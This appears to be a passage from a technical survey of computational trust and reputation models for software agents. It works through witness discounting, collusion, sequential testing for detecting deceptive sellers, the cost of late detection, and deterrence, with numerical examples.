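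Many models reduce the influence of unreliable witnesses. TRAVOS, a model by Teacy and others, compares a witness's past reports with what the agent later experienced. It uses this comparison to estimate the probability that the witness is accurate, and weights the witness's new reports accordingly.

Even a heavily discounted report can outweigh a buyer's direct experience if the witness claims enough observations. In a simplified example, a buyer has had one honest delivery and four dishonest ones from a seller, so its Beta estimate is 2/7, or 0.29. A witness then reports 40 honest deliveries and 10 dishonest ones. If the buyer accepts the report in full, the estimate rises to 0.74. If it considers the witness only 20% likely to be accurate and counts the report as 8 honest deliveries and 2 dishonest ones, the estimate still rises to 0.59.

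Teacy and colleagues criticise such models on two grounds. First, TRAVOS uses rules of thumb to measure accuracy and set the weights, so it lacks the guarantees of a method derived entirely from probability theory. Second, it wastes information. A witness that always gives one star fewer than the buyer would is still useful, but the model may treat the difference as a sign of unreliability. TRAVOS tolerates small differences, but this only partly solves the problem.

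Their own model, HABIT (Hierarchical And Bayesian Inferred Trust), learns how each witness's reports relate to the agent's experience. Suppose a buyer has dealt with ten sellers that a witness also rated, and the witness praised the five that cheated and condemned the five that delivered what they had announced. When the witness praises an eleventh seller, one version of HABIT gives most weight to the earlier sellers with similar reports, the five cheats. It predicts that the eleventh will cheat too, whereas a model that only discounts reports would ignore this witness.

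Teacy and colleagues compared HABIT with BLADE, an earlier model that can also learn from consistent liars. HABIT was up to twice as accurate at predicting how much an agent would gain from dealing with a partner.

HABIT needs a stable pattern in a witness's reports and enough shared cases to find it. It can learn nothing from a witness that lies at random. A witness that knows the buyer is reversing its reports can mislead the buyer by starting to tell the truth, and HABIT would then need new cases to detect the change.

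### Witnesses that work together

Collusion is harder to deal with because the liars can support one another. A common defence is to discard reports that differ greatly from the rest, assuming that most witnesses are honest. Teacy and colleagues describe two situations in which this fails. If an established seller cheats only a few buyers, their reports will look like outliers and the agent will discard them even though they are true, so it can miss the first warnings. And if a seller is so new that nobody has dealt with it, every report about it must be fictitious, so the majority view is worthless and the agent can accept invented praise.

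Colluding witnesses, like dishonest sellers, can build a good record before they lie. Suppose five witnesses report accurately on nineteen sellers and then falsely praise a twentieth, their accomplice. A buyer that has checked their earlier reports will trust them most when they give this false one.

Recent work tries to stop groups of agents from vouching for their own members. In *Degeneracy-Aware Resilient Resource Allocation in Cell-Free Cache-Aided MU-MIMO Networks* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, an agent's neighbours vote on whether it behaves consistently, and each vote counts in proportion to the voter's trust score. Every agent starts with a score of 1, which moves gradually towards the share of weighted votes in its favour.

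Suppose a dishonest agent has eight neighbours, three of which are accomplices that vote for it, while the five honest ones vote against it. At first it receives 3/8 of the vote, or 0.38, which lowers its trust. Its accomplices lose trust in the same way, so the group's influence falls with every round. Once the accomplices' trust has fallen to 0.2, their three votes count for 0.6 out of 5.6, or 0.11.

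The method assumes that fewer than half of an honest agent's neighbours are dishonest. If five of its eight neighbours colluded to vote against it, an honest agent would start at 0.38 and lose trust in the same way. An attacker that can easily create many identities could produce such a majority.

A buyer can also look for witnesses that make the same mistakes. If three independent witnesses each misreport one seller in ten, all three will misreport the same seller only about once in a thousand cases. If this happens twice in twenty purchases, it is unlikely to be chance. The witnesses might still be innocent, because a seller that treated those three well and everyone else badly would produce the same pattern. The buyer can see the pattern only after making the bad purchases.

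Collusion works best when relationships are short. Ramchurn and colleagues report simulations by Sen and Dutta in which colluding liars did well when there were few interactions and many agents that always cooperated. In the other conditions tested, agents that reciprocated good treatment did better. In related work, such agents learned over time to resist colluders by sharing their experiences.

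### Reasons to report truthfully

Most of these models assume that witnesses answer for free, which Ramchurn and colleagues consider a strong assumption. A witness may prefer to keep a good seller to itself, or to discredit a rival to look better by comparison.

Many witnesses don't report. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that eBay's total of positive and negative ratings is biased upwards when buyers with bad experiences stay silent. Suppose a seller satisfies 90 buyers and disappoints 10. If all the satisfied buyers leave a rating but only half of the disappointed ones do, 95% of the seller's ratings will be positive. Here the missing reports are of failures, so TrustNet's correction for hidden successes would make the error worse.

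A buyer could pay witnesses for accuracy. In one standard scheme, the witness reports a probability r that the seller will be honest, and the buyer later pays it 1 − (r − x)², where x is 1 if the seller was honest and 0 if not. A witness that believes the probability is 0.8 can expect a payment of 0.84 if it reports 0.8, but only 0.68 if it reports 0.4. Its expected payment is highest when it reports its true belief.

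The payment has to outweigh whatever the witness gains by lying. In this example, a false report of 0.4 costs the witness 0.16, so a rival can buy the lie by offering more than that. The buyer also learns x only if it places the order. If a low rating sends it elsewhere, it will not find out what the witness has earned.

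## Calculating how many rounds detection takes

A buyer may need 185 rounds to measure a seller's honesty to within ten percentage points, but it needs only three to five on average to recognise a seller that fails in half its rounds. Both figures assume that the seller fails with the same probability in every round, independently of the other rounds.

### Estimating honesty to within a margin

Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt (2002), in *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation*, set a minimum number of encounters, m, below which an agent should not fully rely on its estimate of a partner:

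m ≥ −(1 / (2ε²)) × ln(δ/2)

Here ε is the error the agent will tolerate in the estimate, and δ is the probability it accepts of missing by that much or more. The threshold comes from the Hoeffding bound, a standard result in probability theory. After n independent rounds, the chance that T = e/n misses the true probability by a or more is at most:

2 × exp(−2na²)

If the agent wants this chance to be no more than d, it can solve for n:

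n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2a²)

This is the same threshold, with a in place of ε and d in place of δ. For a = 0.1 and d = 0.05, ln(40) is 3.69, and dividing it by 0.02 gives 184.4, so the buyer needs 185 rounds. At one order a week, that takes more than three and a half years.

Halving the margin of error from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the number of rounds required, from 185 to 738. Cutting the chance of a miss from 5% to 1%, with the margin still at 0.1, raises the number only from 185 to 265.

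The bound holds for every level of honesty, so it overestimates the number of rounds needed in any particular case. A seller that keeps its word half the time has the most variable record, and even for that seller about 96 rounds are enough. About 20 are enough for a seller that keeps its word in 95% of rounds. But the buyer cannot choose the smaller number in advance, because it does not yet know how honest the seller is.

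Mui and colleagues also use m to weight short records. If an agent has had fewer than m encounters with a partner, the reliability of its estimate is the number of encounters divided by m. With m at 185, a record of 37 encounters has a reliability of 0.2. For information passed along a chain of witnesses, Mui and colleagues multiply the reliabilities of the links, so two links with reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.08.

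They call this straight-line rule a first approximation, and it undervalues short records. A record of 47 rounds, about a quarter of 185, already reduces the margin of error to 0.2, only twice the target, but the rule gives it a reliability of 0.25.

A second rule in the paper is harder to defend. Mui and colleagues treat an estimate as unreliable when the share of encounters in which both agents made the same move is below 1 − δ. This confuses the partner's behaviour with the amount of evidence about it. If a partner betrayed a cooperative agent in all 200 rounds, the share would be zero, and the agent would have to treat an extremely clear record as unreliable. Mui and colleagues also admit that it is unrealistic to assume repeated encounters between the same two agents are independent.

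### Measuring certainty in a trust value

After each round, a buyer can calculate how precisely the record lets it estimate the seller's honesty, so it does not have to fix the number of rounds in advance.

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, define an agent's confidence as the probability that the partner's true honesty lies within a chosen margin of the trust value. This is the share of the area under the Beta distribution's curve that falls within the margin. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is 0.2 before the first round. It is 0.58 for a seller that has kept its word in 8 of 10 rounds and 0.99 for one that has kept it in 80 of 100, although the two sellers' Beta estimates are close.

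The number of rounds an agent needs to reach a given confidence depends on the seller's record. It reaches 0.95 after 18 rounds with a seller that never fails, but needs more than 90 with one that fails every other time. In TRAVOS, an agent asks witnesses only when its confidence is below a set minimum. Once it has more experience of its own, the small gain in accuracy may not justify the effort of asking and the risk of a misleading report.

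*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) uses a measure of certainty that needs no margin. Before any rounds, the Beta curve is a flat line. As evidence comes in, the curve rises above that line in some places and falls below it in others. Certainty is the area above the line and under the curve.

Certainty is 0.19 after one honest and one dishonest round and about 0.82 after 100 of each, although both records put the probability of honesty at 0.5. Conflicting evidence lowers certainty, so two honest rounds give 0.38, twice as much as one of each. A single dishonest round gives 0.25. Wang and colleagues report 0.99 for 100 dishonest rounds, but their formula gives about 0.95.

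Neither measure shows whether the buyer should shun a seller. Suppose a newcomer fails in all of its first five rounds. The buyer's confidence, as TRAVOS defines it, is only 0.58, because the newcomer's true honesty could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to about 0.4. Yet the same Beta curve gives only a 1.6% chance that the newcomer is honest more than half the time, so the buyer can stop ordering long before it has a precise estimate.

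### Waiting for the first lie

A buyer that relies on outcomes cannot catch a liar before the liar has lied. If a partner lies with probability q in each round, the chance that n rounds pass without a lie is:

(1 − q)^n

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie, the buyer needs enough rounds to bring this down to 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

| Probability of a lie in each round | Average round of the first lie | Rounds for a 50% chance of seeing one | Rounds for a 95% chance |
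|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 299 |

When q is small, the last column is roughly 3/q. The same arithmetic shows that a clean record is weak evidence of complete honesty. After 29 honest rounds, a buyer has good evidence that the seller lies in fewer than 10% of rounds, but a seller that lies in 1% of rounds has a 75% chance of producing the same record.

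The fraction e/n doesn't account for this possibility, because it gives a zero chance of a lie after any clean record. In *Probabilistic Computational Trust*, Krukow, Nielsen and Sassone compared the fraction with Mui and colleagues' Beta estimate using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The fraction did better only for partners that always or never keep their word. For every other partner, its average divergence is infinite because it sometimes gives a possible outcome zero probability.

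Detection takes longer when the buyer's checks miss some lies. If the buyer misses one lie in five, a seller that lies in 10% of rounds appears to lie in 8%, and the buyer needs 36 rounds instead of 29 for a 95% chance of catching a lie.

The detection delay starts with the first lie, so it does not include the wait before that lie. The buyer loses nothing to deception while the seller keeps its word. But if the wait is long, the buyer may have given the seller years of orders, and perhaps larger ones, before it has any evidence.

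### Telling lies from honest error

Krukow and colleagues describe a case in which one interaction is enough to tell good agents from bad, because good agents always produce one outcome and bad agents always produce another. In real markets even honest sellers make mistakes, so the buyer has to judge whether it has seen more failures than honest error would explain.

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, presented a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The buyer compares two descriptions of the seller. In this example, an honest seller fails in 5% of rounds and a deceiver in 50%. The buyer then keeps a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the seller's record if it is a deceiver divided by the probability of the same record if it is honest. The ratio starts at 1, and the test works as follows:

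1. After a failure, the buyer multiplies the ratio by 0.50/0.05, or 10.
2. After a kept promise, it multiplies the ratio by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53.
3. If the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α or more, it classifies the seller as deceptive and stops.
4. If the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) or less, it classifies the seller as honest and stops.
5. Otherwise, it observes another round.

The buyer accepts a probability α of excluding an honest agent and a probability β of clearing a deceiver. If both are 5%, the upper threshold is 19 and the lower is 1/19, or about 0.053.

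Suppose a seller keeps its word, fails, keeps its word and fails again. The ratio starts at 1, then moves to 0.53, 5.3, 2.8 and 27.7, so the buyer classifies the seller as deceptive in the fourth round. Two failures at the start would raise the ratio to 100 and end the test in the second round, while five kept promises at the start would lower it to 0.04 and clear the seller.

### The average length of Wald's test

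The average number of rounds is easier to find with logarithms, because each round then adds to a running total instead of multiplying a ratio. The average total when the test stops equals the average number of rounds times the average amount added per round, a rule known as Wald's identity and given in TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*.

For a deceiver that fails half the time, a failure adds 2.30 to the total and a kept promise subtracts 0.64, so the total rises by an average of 0.83 per round. The test ends with the total at about 2.94 (the logarithm of 19) in 95% of cases and at about −2.94 in the other 5%, so the final total averages 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.83 gives about 3.2 rounds.

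If the deceiver fails in only 10% of rounds, each failure doubles the ratio and each kept promise lowers it by about 5%. The average step is 0.0207, so the test takes about 128 rounds. The table gives the same calculation for other deceiver failure rates, with honest agents still failing in 5% of rounds.

| Deceiver's failure rate | Average rounds to identify a deceiver | Average rounds to clear an honest agent |
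|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 20% | 19 | 28 |
| 10% | 128 | 159 |
| 7.5% | about 460 | about 520 |

These approximations ignore overshoot. The ratio usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it, and the effect is large when one failure multiplies the ratio by 10. For the deceiver that fails half the time, working through the possible sequences gives an average of about four and a half rounds. In return, the test makes fewer mistakes than the buyer allowed: it excludes about 2% of honest agents and clears about 4% of deceivers. The approximation is closer for a deceiver that fails in 10% of rounds, because each outcome moves the ratio much less.

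The test counts from the first round rather than from the first deception. A deceiver that fails half the time usually first fails in the first or second round, so the delay after that failure averages about two and a half rounds. But about one in twenty such deceivers is still unclassified after ten rounds.

In the four rounds of the relay experiment with the misreported cells, the test would identify 69% of agents that fail half the time, each after at least two failures.

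### When the assumed failure rates are wrong

The designer must choose the two failure rates before the test begins. If the designer assumes that deceivers fail in 50% of rounds, the test tends to clear any agent that fails in less than about 22% of them, because the average step for such an agent is negative. A deceiver that fails in 10% of rounds has a 59% chance of keeping its first five promises, which is enough to pass the test.

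The designer could set the deceivers' rate at 10% instead. The test would then take more than 100 rounds on average to identify that deceiver, and it would misclassify most honest sellers whose equipment fails in 10% of rounds as deceivers.

In computer security, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) used Wald's test in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* to identify computers that scan a network for vulnerable servers. This is a favourable case because scanners try addresses at random, so their connection attempts fail much more often than those of ordinary users. In practice, the method needed only four or five attempts to identify a scanner, which is close to the figure for a seller that fails half the time. A seller that rarely lies is harder to detect because its failure rate is close to an honest seller's.

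### Allowing for the share of deceivers

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence from one seller's record. To find the probability that the seller is a deceiver, the buyer also needs the base rate, the share of deceivers in the population.

Suppose 1% of agents are deceivers, so the odds that a newcomer is a deceiver are 1 to 99. If deceivers fail in 50% of rounds and honest agents in 5%, each failure multiplies the odds by 10. After one failure the odds are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. After two straight failures the probability is about 50%, and after three it is about 91%.

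| Share of deceivers | After one failure | After two straight failures | After three straight failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

In this example, making deceivers ten times rarer means that the buyer needs about one more straight failure to be equally sure.

In Wald's test, an α of 5% means that the buyer excludes 5% of honest agents, not that 5% of the agents it excludes are honest. How many of the excluded agents are honest also depends on the base rate. If 1% of agents are deceivers, about five in six of the excluded agents will be honest, as with the buyer that shuns any seller after one bad delivery.

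A buyer that wants to be at least 95% sure before classifying a seller as deceptive needs final odds of at least 19 to 1. If the starting odds are 1 to 99 rather than even, the likelihood ratio has to reach 19 × 99, or 1,881, instead of 19. The average number of rounds needed to identify a deceiver then rises from about 3 to about 8 if it fails half the time, and from about 128 to about 340 if it fails in 10% of rounds. These figures again ignore overshoot.

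Wald's test did produce many false alarms on real traffic. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, analysed the sources that Jung and colleagues' method flagged in two networks and found that between 19% and 50% of them were harmless. The rarity of scanners could contribute to this, and so could a wrong estimate of how often ordinary connections fail. Alsaleh and van Oorschot note that machines and services now come and go in many networks, which can make innocent attempts fail. When they added information about which services were active to the test, false alarms fell by an average of 77% in one dataset and 29% in another.

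### Which delays a better rule can remove

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or smaller error probabilities needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whether the agent is honest or deceptive. The averages of about 3 and 128 rounds are therefore lower limits for any method that uses only independent yes-or-no outcomes and keeps both errors to 5%. Overshoot can only add to these averages. The same limits apply to more sophisticated learning algorithms. Witnesses can supply the observations sooner but cannot reduce the number required.

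The buyer can lower the limits by accepting more mistakes. If it allows a 20% rate for each kind of mistake, the averages fall to about 1 round and 40 rounds. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind does.

Many practical rules take more rounds than they need. A common one is to observe a fixed number of rounds and then decide. Keeping both error rates within 5% this way takes 11 rounds for a deceiver that fails half the time, and about 290 for one that fails 10% of the time. Wald's test usually takes fewer rounds because it stops once the evidence is clear enough.

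A buyer that waits for a precise estimate before classifying any seller does much worse. If it waits 185 rounds, a seller that fails half the time will have delivered about 90 bad batches. Nearly all of this delay comes from measuring honesty more precisely than the decision requires.

Old evidence can also delay detection. With e/n, the score of the seller that began lying after 30 honest rounds stayed above 0.8 until its eighth lie. A Wald test that began in round 31, with the same failure rates as before, would identify the seller after two lies. This comparison gives the test an unfair advantage, because the buyer would not know when to start it.

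Wald's test has a related weakness if the buyer runs it only once. Jung, Schechter and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, note that the earlier scanning method did not re-evaluate computers it had judged benign. A computer can pass the test and become infected afterwards, so they designed a system that keeps monitoring. A buyer that clears a seller after five good deliveries likewise has to keep checking it.

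The buyer can also detect deception in fewer rounds by recording more about each one, because the lower limits apply only to the outcomes it records. Suppose only one honest failure in twenty misses the announced quality by 30 points or more, while every failure by a deceiver does. Honest sellers then miss by that much in 0.25% of rounds and deceivers in 50%, so one such delivery multiplies the likelihood ratio by 200 instead of 10. If 1% of sellers are deceivers, that delivery raises the probability of deception to 67%, compared with 9% when the buyer records only that the seller failed.

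## What late detection costs and where to set the threshold

A slow test is expensive only if the buyer loses money while it runs. Let G be the buyer's gain from an honest round and L its loss from a deceptive one. If the trust value T is a good estimate of the partner's honesty, the next round is worth on average:

T × G − (1 − T) × L

This is positive when:

T > L / (G + L)

With G = 1, the threshold is 0.91 for L = 10 and 0.99 for L = 100. Ordering from a seller with a trust value of 0.7 is worthwhile only if a bad batch costs less than about 2.3 times what a good one earns. If honest errors cost as much as lies, T should be the probability that the round goes well for any reason.

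The rule counts only the payoff of the next round, not what the buyer learns from it, so it is too strict for a stranger. The Beta estimate starts at 0.5 for a newcomer and passes 0.91 after ten honest rounds and 0.99 after a hundred, but a buyer that applied the threshold from the start would never place the first order. Suppose half of all newcomers always keep their word, the other half never do, and L is 10. The first order loses 4.5 on average, but the buyer learns which kind of seller it has, and each later order from an honest one earns 1. The buyer comes out ahead if it expects to place at least ten more orders with a seller that passes.

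### The loss while the test runs

Suppose a deceptive partner fails in 5% of rounds and honest agents fail in 0.5%. At L = 100, a buyer dealing with the deceptive partner gains an average of 0.95 per round and loses an average of 5, for a net loss of 4.05. Wald's test, with both error rates at 5%, needs about 37 rounds on average to identify the partner as deceptive, and the buyer loses about 151 over those rounds.

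At L = 10 the same partner earns the buyer 0.45 a round. Its trust value of 0.95 is above the threshold, so the buyer should keep it unless a better partner is available. An honest agent would earn the buyer 0.945 a round.

The next table repeats the calculation for L = 100 with other deceivers. Honest agents still fail in 0.5% of rounds.

| Deceiver's failure rate | Average rounds to identify it | Loss per round | Total loss |
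|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 9.10 | 115 |
| 5% | 37 | 4.05 | 151 |
| 3% | 91 | 2.03 | 185 |
| 2% | 206 | 1.02 | 211 |

The test takes sixteen times as long to identify the last deceiver as the first, but the total loss less than doubles. A partner that is hard to tell from an honest one usually does less harm in each round. A deceiver with a failure rate below about 1% is profitable to deal with even at L = 100, so the buyer loses nothing by failing to notice it.

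These figures ignore overshoot. Working through the possible sequences for the partner that fails in 5% of rounds shows that the test takes about 49 rounds on average, during which the buyer loses about 200. The test also clears about one such deceiver in twenty. If the buyer then stops checking and places 1,000 more orders, it loses another 4,050 to each cleared deceiver. Averaged over all deceivers of this kind, that is about 200 each, as much as the buyer loses during the test.

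### When rare lies are expensive

Rare deception does not by itself multiply the buyer's losses. Suppose that honest sellers never ship an empty crate, that some deceivers occasionally do, and that the buyer always notices. The first empty crate then proves that the seller is a deceiver, so the buyer loses L only once, however late that crate comes. If L = 100 and each good order gains the buyer 1, a seller that ships an empty crate in 1% of rounds first completes 99 good orders on average, leaving the buyer 1 worse off. A seller that does so in half its rounds first completes one good order on average, leaving the buyer 99 worse off.

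The loss grows when a lie looks like an error. The partner that fails in 5% of rounds fails about two and a half times on average before the test ends, because one failure is not enough to exclude it.

The loss also grows when lies go unnoticed. If the buyer notices only one lie in five, it will have suffered five on average by the time it notices one. At L = 100 that is a loss of 500, even if one noticed lie is enough to convince the buyer that the seller is deceptive. Checking deliveries more carefully may save a buyer more than using a better formula for T.

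High stakes have a similar effect, since a seller may choose to lie on its largest order. Finally, a deceiver can repeat the same lie to many buyers. If 100 buyers keep separate records, each has to be cheated once before it learns, for a total loss of 10,000. If they share records promptly and honestly, a report of the first lie can protect the other 99.

Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, simulated agents that learn separately in this way. Each of 100 agents had to deliver 500 packages from a central depot and could ask another agent there to carry one for it. Selfish agents asked for help but never gave any. The others, called reciprocative agents, decided at random, with this chance of helping:

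1 / (1 + exp((C − w × A − B) / 0.75))

C is the extra cost of helping, A is the average cost of the helper's own tasks, and B is what the helper has gained from the other agent so far minus the cost of helping that agent. The designer sets w, which controls how willing agents are to help a stranger.

An agent working alone would spend about 4 units of time on each package. If A is set to 4, a stranger asking for help that takes 4 units has about a 6.5% chance of getting it when w is 0.5, and more than 99% when w is 2. The agent with the higher w also takes longer to stop helping a partner that gives nothing back. For a request that takes 2 units, an agent with w at 0.5 has an even chance of helping at the first meeting. An agent with w at 2 falls to an even chance only when it has given 6 more units than it has received. A selfish agent can therefore take those 6 units from every such partner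 in turn.

With w at 0.5, reciprocative agents finished their deliveries sooner than selfish ones until about 80% of the population was selfish. With w at 2, selfish agents did better in every mixture. But when only 10% of agents were selfish, both types finished sooner with w at 2 than at 0.5, because the reciprocative agents were less cautious and formed more partnerships with one another.

When agents added up everyone's balances before deciding whether to help, selfish agents lost most of their advantage. Sharing records this way also let honest agents keep the higher setting, because they lost less by being willing to trust.

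### The cost of shunning honest partners

A buyer that excludes an honest agent loses what that agent would have earned for it. At L = 100, an honest agent that fails in 0.5% of rounds earns the buyer an average of 0.495 a round, or 99 over 200 rounds.

Suppose a buyer deals with 1,000 partners, ten of which are deceivers that fail in 5% of rounds. The buyer cannot replace a partner it shuns, and it would otherwise have placed 200 more orders with each honest one. The first column below shows the chance of excluding an honest partner that the buyer is willing to accept. Lowering this chance raises the upper threshold of Wald's test.

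| Chance of excluding an honest partner | Average rounds to identify a deceiver | Loss to ten deceivers | Loss from false exclusions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 | 1,510 | 4,900 | 6,410 |
| 1% | 59 | 2,380 | 980 | 3,360 |
| 0.1% | 89 | 3,620 | 100 | 3,720 |

The table leaves out the loss from clearing a deceiver, because the chance of doing so is 5% in every row. It also leaves out overshoot. The quickest of the three tests has the highest total loss because it excludes about 50 honest partners to catch ten deceivers. Lowering the chance of excluding an honest partner from 5% to 1% adds 22 rounds to the average delay but nearly halves the total loss. Lowering it further raises the total again.

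The best threshold depends on how many partners are deceivers and how easily honest ones can be replaced. If 100 of the 1,000 partners were deceivers, a test with a 5% chance of false exclusion would cost about 19,500 in total and one with a 1% chance about 24,700, so the quicker 5% test would be cheaper. It is also cheaper when honest partners are easy to replace. With ten deceivers and a search cost of 5 for each replacement, the 5% test costs about 1,760 and the 1% test about 2,430. Some of the delay that critics complain about comes from trying not to exclude honest agents, and a buyer with plenty of alternatives has less reason to accept that delay.

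A buyer that can switch sellers easily loses little by wrongly dropping an honest one, but that seller loses all its future orders from the buyer, or from every buyer if they share a blacklist. Sen gives another reason not to shun an agent permanently when it fails to help. The agent may have been busy or something may have gone wrong, and shunning it would end a relationship that was useful to both sides. Sen's agents become less likely to help a partner as their balance with it worsens, and more likely again as the balance recovers.

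### When liars prosper

So far each partner has behaved in a fixed way, but real agents may switch to whatever behaviour benefits them most. Sen and Dutta (2002), in *The evolution and stability of cooperative traits*, criticised earlier experiments for fixing the mix of behaviours in a group, and argued that rational agents would change their behaviour after seeing how well others did.

The colluding liars in their simulations prospered only when agents interacted rarely and many of them always cooperated. Ramchurn and colleagues conclude from this that agents cannot build trust if they interact too little.

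The loss calculation suggests why both conditions matter. A liar that meets 50 agents once each can cheat all 50, even if none of them would trust it again, because exclusion only prevents later meetings. Sen accepts this limit, noting that selfishness is the logical choice when agents meet only once or a very few times. An agent that always cooperates never excludes anyone, so the liar can cheat it again.

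This partly supports the complaint about learning from history. When relationships are short, a buyer gains little from identifying a deceiver it will not meet again, unless it passes the information on.

### How accurate a detector must be to deter lying

A detector can deter sellers from cheating if they expect it to catch them, so it can save a buyer money even if it never catches anyone. Vu and Aberer (2008) calculated how accurate a detector must be to do this in *Effective Usage of Computational Trust Models in Rational Environments*. In their analysis, a buyer uses a trust model to judge whether a seller's latest rating is reliable. The trust model reports cheating if the rating is bad and it judges the rating reliable, or if the rating is good and it judges the rating unreliable. Buyers stop dealing with a seller after k such reports.

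Suppose the trust model misjudges at most a share ε of ratings of either kind. If k is 1, a seller that cheats has at least a 1 − ε chance of being blacklisted, while an honest one has at most an ε chance. Cheating therefore adds at least 1 − 2ε to the risk of losing all future sales. For general k, Vu and Aberer put the added risk at (1 − ε)^k − ε^k. A rational seller cooperates when this risk, multiplied by the value of its remaining sales, exceeds what it would gain by cheating now. It will then keep its word in all but its last Δ sales, where:

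Δ = v / (u × ((1 − ε)^k − ε^k))

Here v is the most a seller can gain by cheating once, and u is the least it earns from an honest sale. Δ is rounded down but is never less than 1. When v equals u, the formula gives:

| Error rate ε | Δ for k = 1 | Δ for k = 5 | Δ for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| 45% | 10 | 31 | 456 |

Vu and Aberer conclude that any error rate below 50% is enough for sellers that stay indefinitely. If sellers make few sales, or if k is high, the rate has to be below about 5%. They argue that preventing sellers from returning under new names matters more than a sophisticated trust model.

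The conclusion about long-lived sellers is too optimistic. The proof calculates the value of an honest seller's future assuming it will make all its remaining sales, but a detector that is often wrong will blacklist it by mistake. With k = 1 and an error rate of 5%, an honest seller could have as little as an 8% chance of making 50 sales without being blacklisted. A seller that expects to be blacklisted soon anyway has less to lose by cheating.

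With this allowed for, and if the detector errs as often as the bound permits, a seller with no planned end date cooperates only if v/u is at most (1 − 2ε)/ε. The error rate must then be at most 33% when cheating gains as much as an honest sale earns, about 8% when it gains ten times as much, and about 1% when it gains a hundred times as much. When cheating gains much more than an honest sale, even a very long relationship does not make up for a poor detector.

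Raising k reduces false exclusion. By Vu and Aberer's formula, going from k = 1 to k = 2 leaves Δ unchanged, because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. But an honest seller's risk from each sale falls from ε to ε², or from 5% to 0.25% at an error rate of 5%. This assumes that two buyers judge the same sale independently. If reports from different sales add up, an honest seller will collect its second mistaken report after about 40 judgements.

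Vu and Aberer show that a buyer can deter cheating by using an accurate but expensive detector at random and believing the ratings otherwise. With ε at 35%, v equal to u and 50 sales remaining, checking about 7% of the time is enough. The required share rises as the seller's last sale approaches.

In their simulations, which started with 256 agents, strategic sellers cooperated in most transactions when sellers averaged 50 transactions each. When the average fell below ten, the trust models had too little data, their error rates passed 50%, and cooperation dropped sharply. Deterrence, like detection, therefore needs relationships long enough to produce a record.

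Deterrence also works only on sellers that care about future income. Vu and Aberer still recommend sophisticated models against malicious agents that want to do damage no matter how much they lose.

### What a test of a trust model should record

To compare two models, a buyer needs at least three measurements: the detection delay, the net loss before exclusion, and the share of honest agents excluded. An experimenter can get them by adding deceivers whose first lie comes in a known round, and by running the same model against honest agents that sometimes make mistakes. Reporting all three at several thresholds would show whether a model is better or only reduces one kind of loss by increasing another.

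An evaluation should separately count the deceivers that the model never catches. If an experiment with the 5% deceiver lasts only 20 rounds, Wald's test would exclude about 26% of such deceivers. The average time to exclusion among those caught would be less than 20 rounds, although the true average is about 49.

Most of the published evaluations discussed so far do not measure what agents lose before they detect a deceiver. Sen measures the average time agents take to complete all 500 deliveries. Vu and Aberer run their simulations until they converge, then report error rates, cooperation, earnings and message costs, but not detection delay. Yu and Singh track agents' prediction error over time, which shows how fast the agents learned but not what they lost while learning. The chart by Schillo and colleagues comes closer because it shows groups' earnings from the first rounds, but it does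 not show detection delay.

The Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed was meant to give researchers a common way to compare trust models. Agents appraised paintings for clients and could buy opinions and reputation reports from one another, and the agent with the most money at the end won. An agent's final balance combines the money it lost to deception with the profits it missed by avoiding honest partners and the effect of its skill in buying opinions, so the balance cannot show why an agent lost.

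Long-run averages can also favour the wrong model. Suppose one model loses 100 over its first ten rounds and then earns 1 a round, while another is never deceived but avoids so many honest sellers that it earns only 0.78 a round. After 500 rounds, both have earned 390. If the relationship ends after 50 rounds, the first has lost 60 and the second has earned 39. An experiment that starts measuring only after the agents have settled down would leave out the early loss and rank the first model higher.

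Research on network scanning reports more of what a buyer needs. Jung and colleagues reported how many connection attempts their test needed to identify a scanner, and Alsaleh and van Oorschot counted how many of the flagged sources were harmless. To choose a threshold from these figures, an operator would also need to know how much harm is done by each of a scanner's attempts and by blocking a harmless machine.

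## Agents that build a good record before deceiving

The detection times calculated so far assume that a partner fails with the same probability in every round. A partner that knows how others score it can instead behave honestly until they trust it, and then lie. After 100 honest rounds, a seller that starts lying in every round keeps T = e/n at or above 0.8 through 25 lies, or one lie for every four honest rounds. The Beta estimate drops below 0.8 only one lie sooner, on the 25th instead of the 26th.

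The lies can earn as much as all the honest rounds before them. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) simulates a market in which a seller's profit on an honest sale is 25% of the price, but a seller that ships nothing keeps the whole price. If all prices are equal, 25 frauds earn as much as 100 honest sales, so a seller that commits 25 frauds after 100 honest sales doubles its profit before its score falls below 0.8.

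### Small honest deals before a large fraud

A seller can also be honest on small orders and cheat on a large one, an attack that Kerr and Cohen call value imbalance. Suppose it delivers twenty orders worth 1 each as promised and then ships nothing for an order worth 100. T is still 20/21, or 0.95. A score that weights each order by its value falls to 20/120, or 0.17, and anyone who sees that score will stay away.

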